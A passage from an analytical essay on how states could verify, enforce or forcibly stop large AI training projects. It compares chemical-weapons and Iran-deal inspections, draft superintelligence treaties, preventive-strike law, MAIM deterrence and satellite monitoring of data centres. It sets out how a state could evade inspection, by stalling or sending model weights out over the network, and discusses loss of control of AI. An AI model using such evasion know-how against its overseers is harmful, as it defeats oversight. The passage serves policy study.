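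The list also allows the host to cover computers and log them off. This hardly hinders inspectors looking for nerve agents in a chemical plant, but in a computing centre it would hide what they came to see. An AI treaty could adopt the chemical weapons treaty's voting rule almost unchanged, but it would need its own managed access rules.

### Iran's 24 days

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, known as the JCPOA, set a deadline for resolving the kind of access dispute that the IAEA's older procedures leave open. If the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work in Iran, it first told Iran why and asked for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, which NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal* describes as being within 24 hours. If Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days from the request to find a solution. A Joint Commission of the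 deal's participants then had up to seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

The commission had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. For these disputes, the commission had to meet within three days of a request instead of the usual week, according to *Joint Commission*, a text from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). In *Resolution 2231*, adopted in July 2015, the UN Security Council also asked the IAEA's director general to report at any time on problems that directly affected Iran's commitments.

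Critics focused on the delay. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts the final text with the framework announced that April, under which Iran would have to "grant access to the IAEA to investigate suspicious sites". The 24 days began only with the request for access, and the questions and answers that came before the request had no time limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) saw another weakness in the statement that the commission would "advise" on the necessary means, which suggested that the powers would not themselves decide what Iran had to do.

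Defenders of the deal could answer that traces of uranium last much longer than 24 days, but that answer does not apply to computing, because an operator can erase files in minutes. Defenders could also fairly say that a slow procedure with a fixed deadline is better than a special inspection, which might never happen.

### Who does the inspecting

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks for patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. For thirteen years, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In treaties with many members, an international body supplies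 the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent in two-party treaties. These bodies also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

The figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and they show the terms negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether they worked. Many of the 99 mechanisms come from the same agreements, so they are not all independent cases. But the pattern makes sense. Two governments can arrange to visit each other, whereas a hundred would find it very hard to organise thousands of mutual visits, and a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

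For AI, the three authors recommend a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Their boldest proposal is that an anomaly in the computing data should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that states tend not to use formal challenges when the suspect has a powerful patron, so verification should not depend on someone being willing to make an accusation.

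An automatic trigger would spare State B a diplomatic quarrel, but members would have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly. Either a new forecasting model or a training run could make State A's electricity use jump. A threshold low enough to catch a careful cheat would also send inspectors repeatedly to innocent sites. Most of the data would come from inside the suspect's territory, so the trigger would still depend on consent that the suspect could withdraw.

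The authors also warn that hiring inspectors could be hard. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI rules to need constant revision because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely fit.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

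The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation by the paper's figures.

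The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inside monitored facilities, members would accept continuous checks by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and a new technical body would rerun some of the declared work to check these declarations. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, the draft also restricts some research and provides for interviews with researchers and for American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations.

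Challenge inspections cover suspected sites outside this system. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls for one, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

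Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Their council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself or a friendly state. *Article X*, a related draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority. It keeps the other main terms, including the 24 hours, the 20 inspections a year and the approval of inspectors by both sides. A majority of a two-member council is both members, so the different voting rule would matter only after other states joined.

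One argument for the consensus rule is that neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a treaty that lets the other send inspectors into its laboratories against its will, and a treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the world's advanced AI development. But the rule would make challenge inspections weakest against the two countries best able to build dangerous systems. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the technical body learns.

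### Plan A's audited data centres

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan that relies less on accusations. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the inspections would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and send inspectors to the factories. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and other evidence, and move them into licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites, mainly to check that monitoring equipment was in place and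 that nobody had tampered with it. This equipment would show both sides what the chips were doing. Companies could keep training AI there, up to a capability limit that the two countries would raise together.

Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, with no global regulator running the system. They estimate an initial hardware cost of less than ten billion dollars and an increase of 0.1 to 1 per cent in the price of each new data centre. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a sympathetic critique, some of the newest computers would also be located where the other side could reach them if the deal collapsed, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing the advantage it wanted.

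Plan A would place auditors inside licensed sites from the start, so no one would have to make an accusation to get them in. This resembles the Votkinsk arrangement, under which each rival's inspectors lived beside one of the other's most sensitive plants, except that the inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the factory. Suspicion would shift to chips outside the licensed sites, which Plan A relies on outside monitoring to find.

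### The weather centre, day by day

Suppose State A and State B, neither a superpower, had both joined an AI treaty before their quarrel began. State A has not registered the weather centre as an AI site, and it delays for as long as the rules allow. The table compares the chemical timetable with the institute's draft, starting when State B acts on a Monday morning. State B demands an inspection at once under the chemical timetable, but first asks for an explanation under the draft.

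| Time | Chemical timetable | Institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | State B files its request, and the council has 12 hours to stop it | State B reports its concern to State A and the council |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Inspectors land | |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | State A starts recording vehicles that leave the site | |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | State A rejects the boundary State B drew and proposes a wider one | State A acknowledges the concern |
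| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Inspectors reach the wider boundary and begin watching the exits | |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Inspectors enter | State A gives its explanation |
| Second Tuesday, 8 p.m. | Inspectors must leave | The council may still be deliberating |
| 24 hours after the council agrees | | State A must open the site |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, State A can gain three days by disputing the boundary State B requests for the inspection. It cannot use the dispute to exclude a building, because any boundary it proposes instead must include the whole area State B requested, and it must grant access within that area no later than 108 hours after the inspectors land. State A can then stall indoors, because the two sides negotiate how much inspectors may see of each room during the 84 hours allowed for the inspection, and time spent discussing a covered rack leaves less time to inspect.

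By Saturday morning, State A could have far exceeded the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. A site that draws 100 megawatts might run about 70,000 H100-equivalents, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, they would together perform about 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach the limit in about ten hours and perform about twelve times the limit in the five days between State B's request and the inspectors' entry. In the 24 days of the Iran procedure, they could perform nearly 60 times the limit.

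State A could also remove the results. The chemical rules let inspectors check goods vehicles at the gate, but not people or private cars, because a nerve-agent plant is too big to smuggle out that way. A trained model fits on a few disk drives, or can be sent out over the network without passing the gate. The institute's draft also allows searches of people, but its challenge-inspection clause does not provide for monitoring the network during the 24-hour wait.

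The draft could allow an inspection much sooner than the chemical weapons timetable does. State B could skip the request for an explanation, and if the council agreed the same day, inspectors could be inside by Tuesday. But the process could also go on indefinitely, because the council has no deadline and can keep asking for more information. State A could also object to one inspector after another, unless both states had already approved a list. If State A had the support of the United States or China, the inspection might never take place.

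The draft would make the inspectors' job much easier once they are inside, because they would only have to count chips, not work out what the chips had been computing. The Americans who checked exported supercomputers in China could not work that out. More than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips in an unregistered building would be a violation, whether the chips had been used to forecast weather or train a model. An honest State A would have registered the site and accepted monitors from the beginning, but a dishonest one might also register it, call it sensitive for national security, and ask for the more limited physical access that the draft offers such sites.

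### Are the instruments ready?

Scher and colleagues concede that research on AI verification is at an early stage. They write that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring. Until better tools exist, they propose keeping people on site or turning the chips off. Turning the chips off would be safe, but a real weather centre would be unable to produce forecasts in the meantime.

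Others expect the tools fairly soon. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it, and suggests tracking chips or redesigning them to help with monitoring. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment for whitesites would take one or two years to prepare. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* a pilot it is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses network taps and recomputation, the same kind of rerunning that the institute's draft relies on. Amodo has an interest in the pilot's success, and one rack is far smaller than a 100-megawatt site, where the owner may also be trying to defeat the system. A working pilot would still be better evidence than a design alone.

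Better algorithms could undo this progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^22, and a hidden site could be 27 times smaller. Eventually, inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers. This is why the institute would restrict research, the part of the draft that is hardest to verify. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic objected that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from sharing new methods. A defender replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress.

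*What Plan A Cannot Verify* raises an objection that no instrument can resolve. Somebody must judge whether a gap in the computing records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and may be under pressure to reach one conclusion or the other. Every inspection system has this problem. Rules agreed in advance can reduce it by defining which findings count as violations, as the 16-chip limit does.

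*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by a member of the AI Futures Project, reports a different worry, raised by Tom Davidson, about what happens if a treaty fails. He criticises the plan for piling up "dry tinder", because the two countries would keep building data centres while holding back the most dangerous research. If the agreement broke down, they could quickly redirect all that computing power. The post suggests a version that limits chips instead, which would be easier to enforce but would give up some of the economic benefits meant to attract governments to the plan.

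### Would governments sign?

The plans' own supporters are doubtful about the politics. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that the treaty would end the United States' lead in AI and risk leaking secrets. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant who wants to pitch the plan to the Trump administration and its successors thought it "probably won't happen regardless of the timeline".

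The first of their two replies is to start with smaller commitments. Scher and colleagues set out stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and reach the full treaty only later. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and "prepare verification measures". This would not commit either government to admitting inspectors, but it could settle technical questions, such as how to rerun declared work without exposing it, before a crisis makes them urgent.

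The second reply is that a crisis may change minds, and governments will then adopt whatever plan is ready. This is a reasonable motive for drafting treaties now, but it is in tension with the main argument for agreeing early. By the time a crisis creates the political will, governments may already suspect one another of particular secret projects, and a state that is hiding something will bargain for rules that protect it.

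A treaty binds only its members, and State A in the original weather-centre case has not signed one. For states that don't join, Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions first. If those fail, their draft would authorise members to sabotage AI projects, seize chips and, as a last resort, use military force.

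## The case for entering or striking without consent

Suppose State A has refused every request for a visit, has joined no treaty requiring it to accept one, and can count on an ally to veto any action in the Security Council. The argument for acting without its consent has four premises: the suspected project is a grave danger to State B or to everyone; State A is hiding it; peaceful means have failed or would be too slow; and waiting will remove the chance to act, because State A will finish the model and may copy it to other countries.

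The last premise matters most. If State B could wait, it could try more talks, tighter export controls or better intelligence. AI training seems to fit the premise, since a 100-megawatt site could pass the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about ten hours. But the same speed can defeat the argument, because a raid prevents nothing if the model has already been moved elsewhere. State B has to act after it knows enough and before State A has finished, and there may be no time between the two. The argument also depends on the attack working, and past strikes and raids have a mixed record.

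Someone who accepts all four premises may still think an attack is illegal. Governments that use force almost always claim a legal right to do so, and the claims State B could make range from a narrow one that many states accept to broad ones that most reject.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and held that merely supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. Training an AI model is even further from an attack, whatever the model might later do. Read literally, the article requires State B to wait for an armed attack before using force in self-defence.

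Many governments, including the American and British ones, accept a somewhat wider right to act against an attack that is about to happen. They trace this right to a British raid in 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was supplying them. On the night of 29 December a British party crossed to the American bank, boarded the ship, killed at least one man, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that Britain also had to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard in 1842 but maintained that the raid had met it.

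In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general restated the test in modern terms. Force is allowed only if the attack is imminent, no other means would prevent it, and the response is proportionate. Some states think even this test allows too much. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, holds that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should reinterpret it.

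State B's case fails the *Caroline* test because the threat is not imminent. Before the weather centre could harm State B, State A would have to finish a model, decide to use it in an attack and prepare that attack. The answer might change if State B intercepted an order to use the model against its power grid the next morning. Even then, State B would have to choose the smallest action that would stop the attack, perhaps cutting the site's electricity instead of levelling the building.

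Self-defence is an especially poor justification for acting on one of the main fears about AI, that engineers will lose control of a system. If this happened in State A and the system harmed people everywhere, State A would have caused an accident rather than attacked anyone, and Article 51 of the UN Charter gives no right to bomb a country to prevent an accident.

Another excuse in international law, the plea of necessity, covers accidents. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice read "imminent" broadly, saying that a distant peril could qualify if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary's plea failed because the perils it feared were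 too uncertain. State B would have the same difficulty, and the plea cannot excuse aggression. It might at most cover an intrusion into State A's network that copied records and damaged nothing.

### The Begin doctrine and the 2002 strategy

Preventive force targets a danger before an attack is imminent. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it, and said future Israeli governments would do the same. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, but the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States voted in favour, though its ambassador said it objected only because Israel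 had not exhausted peaceful means.

The United States made a broader claim in September 2002. President George W. Bush's *National Security Strategy* argued that the concept of imminence had to change, because lawyers had traditionally looked for visible preparations, such as armies massing at a border, but terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction would give no such warning. It held that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy would strike.

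State B could easily satisfy either doctrine, because it regards State A as an enemy, suspects it of building something dangerous and is unsure of the timing. But State A could say the same about State B, and each would have a right to attack the other first. The UN panel rejected preventive force without the Council's approval for this reason: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

Most states agree with the panel, though they have not always protested. When Israel destroyed a building in Syria in 2007 that it believed was a reactor, hardly any government objected, partly because neither Israel nor Syria would say what had happened. In June 2025, days after Israel began bombing Iran, the leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while many other governments condemned the bombing. Such reactions may help State B judge how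 much trouble to expect, but silence about a secret raid, or sympathy for an ally, is weak evidence that states have accepted a new legal rule.

### When the host is "unwilling or unable"

Some governments claim a right to use force inside a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group from attacking others. The United States made this argument to the UN in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. The best-known raid by troops that the argument might cover is the American one on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan in 2011. In 2016 the lawyers Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten states that had explicitly endorsed the argument. Latin American governments, among others, have objected to stretching self-defence in this way.

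The "unwilling" test concerns a state that will not stop someone else's attack. It would be relevant if a private company or an armed group were running the weather centre and had already used its AI to attack State B, and State A would not intervene. State A's refusal to open the building does not meet the test, because refusing an inspection is not an attack.

### The Caracas raid, January 2026

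On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Dozens of people died. Two days later, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council that the raid was a law enforcement operation and that the United States was not at war with Venezuela.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the raid a dangerous precedent. China and Russia condemned it, and Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain issued a joint statement rejecting unilateral military action. France's foreign minister said it breached the principle against using force. Among other American allies, Germany's chancellor called the legal assessment complex, and Britain's prime minister avoided giving one. Italy's prime minister defended the raid as legitimate, and Argentina's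 president celebrated it.

The raid offers State B little legal support. The United States claimed to be arresting people whom an American court had indicted. It did not claim a right to enter a country to check a suspicion. The judges in the Nicaragua case had observed that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but pleads an exception. The exception the United States pleaded is also hard to reconcile with the *Lotus* judgment, under which a state may legislate about events abroad but not enforce its laws there. If calling a raid law enforcement were enough, State B could make secret AI training a crime, indict the weather centre's director and send troops to arrest him or her.

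The raid is more encouraging to State B as evidence of what a powerful state can get away with. Several governments friendly to the United States were unwilling to call it illegal. A smaller country that did the same could not expect such restraint, and the judges in the Corfu Channel case had warned of this danger.

### Air strikes to enforce a worldwide ban

The best-known call to bomb a data centre came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Time in March 2023, he argued that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and lower the permitted amount of computation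 as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He later stressed that he meant action by states under an international agreement and opposed violence by individuals.

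Yudkowsky's ban would also apply to the states doing the bombing. This gives their attacks a moral advantage over an attack by a State B that trains its own large models. State B can object to State A having powerful AI, but it can hardly argue that nobody should have it.

The same institute's draft treaty of November 2025 turns the idea into a procedure that allows sabotage and military force only after sanctions have failed. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly, and believe a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress the remaining projects enough to remove the threat.

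These clauses could not make an attack on the weather centre lawful, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict. Members, however, can consent in advance to intervention against themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Against outsiders, the coalition would need an order from the Security Council. With the United States and China on the same side, it would have a better chance of getting one than State B has alone, though Russia, Britain and France could each still veto it.

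### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to prevent it. They would fear the result whether or not the rival kept control of its system.

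The response would escalate in stages. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It may then try covert sabotage, for instance by having an insider or malicious software spoil a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them. If these fail, the state can strike the buildings with missiles or aircraft, and then threaten other targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to explain these stages to one another in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

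Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it can be used, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. MAIM therefore requires states to judge what a rival is about to achieve. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August 2025 that states cannot make that judgment reliably. They can count chips and measure electricity use, but progress may come from better algorithms, so they may strike too early or miss the real project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in the same magazine that deterrence has often worked without precise red lines, and that the development to watch for is AI systems doing AI research without people.

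Their reply works better for two superpowers with large intelligence services than for the weather-centre case. State B may learn that machines have taken over the research if it has a source inside State A's laboratory, but with only a satellite picture of a 100-megawatt building, it cannot tell whether State A is seeking world domination or modelling the monsoon.

MAIM is also a prediction about what states will do, and a state that acted as predicted could still be breaking the law. The UN Charter prohibits even threatening an unlawful strike. Milder measures may not violate the prohibition on force, but tampering with computers inside another country can still breach its sovereignty. Espionage is a partial exception because international law has no general ban on spying as such.

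### Planning for a strike on China

Jacob Stokes, a security analyst who served in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommends that American officials rehearse a scenario to work out when and how they might keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It also recommends preparing to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

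In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage its rival's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also discusses bombing, but calls it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

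Even for opponents of strikes, it is sensible to agree in peacetime on what evidence would justify one. Officials in a crisis are under pressure to decide that their evidence is good enough, and a written standard would make that harder. But because the standard would be America's own, it would improve the accuser's judgment without giving China or anyone else a say in it.

Other parts of the report weaken the case for attacking. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. If that is right, the danger is less grave than the first premise requires and there is more time to respond. The report also notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, so it would be hard to claim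 that peaceful means have failed.

### Can a training run be imminent?

Opponents of a strike say the danger from a training run is too remote to count as imminent. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres over how they might be used in the future.

Advocates can reply that the number of days before an attack is a poor measure of imminence when a defender will have only one chance to act. Some governments have moved in this direction. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence that includes the likelihood and scale of the attack and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm. On this view, the last chance for self-defence could come just before a model leaves the facility.

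This is State B's best legal argument, but it still requires an attack to defend against. Wright's factors help a government decide when it may act against an enemy who intends to strike, but they do not establish that a state with a powerful tool intends to use it. The last chance to act may also be impossible to identify. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case State B could believe every month that its last chance had come.

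### Error and escalation

State B might bomb a real weather centre. Defenders of the strike can answer that governments always act on incomplete evidence, and that State A created the uncertainty by refusing a visit. That is a partial answer to State A's government, but no answer to the forecasters in the building or to the farmers and sailors who rely on them.

A more serious reply is that a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster can justify a large chance of a mistake. Whether it does depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the site is secretly training a dangerous system, *q* the probability that the project would end in catastrophe if left alone, *s* the share of that danger that a strike would remove, and *e* the probability that the strike would start a nuclear war. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and nothing else counts, striking makes sense only when

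*p* × *q* × *s* > *e*.

In a hypothetical example, State B is 50 per cent sure of its suspicion and thinks a strike would remove 40 per cent of the danger. It sets *q* at 10 per cent, which Scher and colleagues give as a common estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction. The left side comes to 2 per cent, so State B should not strike if the risk of nuclear war is any higher. Using 10 per cent favours the case for striking, because the estimate covers all future AI and not one building. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that catastrophe is almost certain might set *q* at 95 per cent and accept a war risk of up to 19 per cent. Much of the disagreement about air strikes is therefore about the value of *q*, which cannot be settled by inspecting State A's site or photographing it by satellite.

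The value of *s* matters as much, because destroying one site removes little of the danger if other countries are building the same technology. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore starts with a worldwide ban, and a State B that acted alone and copied only the air strikes would have a much weaker case.

*e* may be close to zero against a state without nuclear weapons, but it would be well above zero against China. SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* reports that after Stokes's proposal, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, threatened that retaliation would go beyond the Asia-Pacific and that missiles would hit the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the government, but any American planner would have to expect a threat of this kind.

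Data centres have already been attacked in a war between states. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged, apparently by a drone that hit nearby (Just Security, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*). *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran. These attacks offer little guidance on whether State B may start a war, because this one had already begun. But they show how readily a state retaliates in kind for an attack on computing sites, and State B presumably has data centres that could be attacked in return.

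Supporters of MAIM reply that the escalation ladder exists to avoid this outcome. A state can begin with a cyberattack that it never admits, and if everyone knows that harsher steps are available, no state should need to take them. But State A may be unable to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing sabotage, and it may retaliate in either case. A secret attack is also a less clear warning, because State A may blame its own engineers for the spoiled training run and start again.

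A RAND proposal would reduce the reasons for striking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Submarines and hardened silos made a surprise attack less tempting then because enough weapons would survive it. If computing capacity could survive in the same way, a strike would achieve less. A State B that was confident of withstanding a rival's breakthrough would also have less reason to treat each suspicious building as its last chance to stop that rival, though it would still want to know what was inside.

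## The case for monitoring from outside

Supporters of outside monitoring think State B will seldom need to enter a building, by invitation or by force. Large-scale AI takes as much electricity as a small city and tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories. State B can learn about both from satellite images, companies' records and people who have worked on the project. It would need to enter only the few places this evidence left unexplained.

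Outside monitoring is most useful for finding undeclared sites and chips. State B already knows where the weather centre is, and judging what it is used for is a separate problem. But even if the weather centre is genuine, State A may own another site that it hasn't declared.

### The right to look from above

A state controls its airspace, so the U-2 flights involved trespass. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out any claim of sovereignty over outer space, so a satellite can photograph State A every day without trespassing. In 1962 Soviet diplomats asked the UN to condemn intelligence-gathering by satellite, but they dropped the demand the following year, when the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own.

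In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the practice into the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", a vague term for satellites, radar and other tools a state uses to watch from outside. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or hinder them by deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its current construction practices. Later treaties repeated these promises, including New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026.

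The ban on concealment gave each side grounds to complain. In the 1970s American crews put prefabricated shelters over Minuteman missile silos while they worked on them, and the Soviet Union objected. The United States denied that it was hiding anything, but in 1977 it cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further. For up to three years, either side could name a base for certain long-range mobile missiles. The other side then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles outside, so that satellites could photograph them without any foreigner entering the base.

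State A has made no such promises to State B. The satellites may still pass overhead, but State A has no duty to keep anything visible. An AI treaty could copy the Cold War clauses, but they would achieve less, because computer halls normally have roofs and opening one up would reveal only rows of cabinets.

### Satellite images and electricity

Cooling equipment and power connections can reveal a large data centre in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. The main halls are very large, with flat and often pale roofs. Around them there may be a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. A warehouse can be just as large, but usually has only trucks and loading bays around it.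 These features vary from country to country, and not every site has all of them.

Images taken over months also show how fast a site is growing. In case studies of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, FAS found that company announcements did not always match the activity visible on the ground. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so small states can afford this kind of monitoring too. This partly addresses the concern in the Corfu Channel judgment about methods that only powerful states can use.

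Researchers disagree about how useful the images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from an image. FAS accepts that images can't show the chips inside a building, but maintains that images support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

The research group Epoch AI makes such estimates by counting fans. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group uses the number and size of a site's fans to model its cooling capacity, then estimates its electricity use and, from that, its computing power. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half what the model gives, so a site that appears to draw 100 megawatts could draw anywhere from 50 to 200, enough for roughly 36,000 to 143,000 H100-equivalents. That is precise enough to show that a site is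 large, but not whether it has kept to an agreed limit.

In November 2025 Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The figure was low partly because the group had concentrated on the United States and was still expanding its search. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should do better. But the group also relied on building permits and other local records, which a secretive government would not publish. Epoch AI warned that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it.

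### Why track chips instead of buildings

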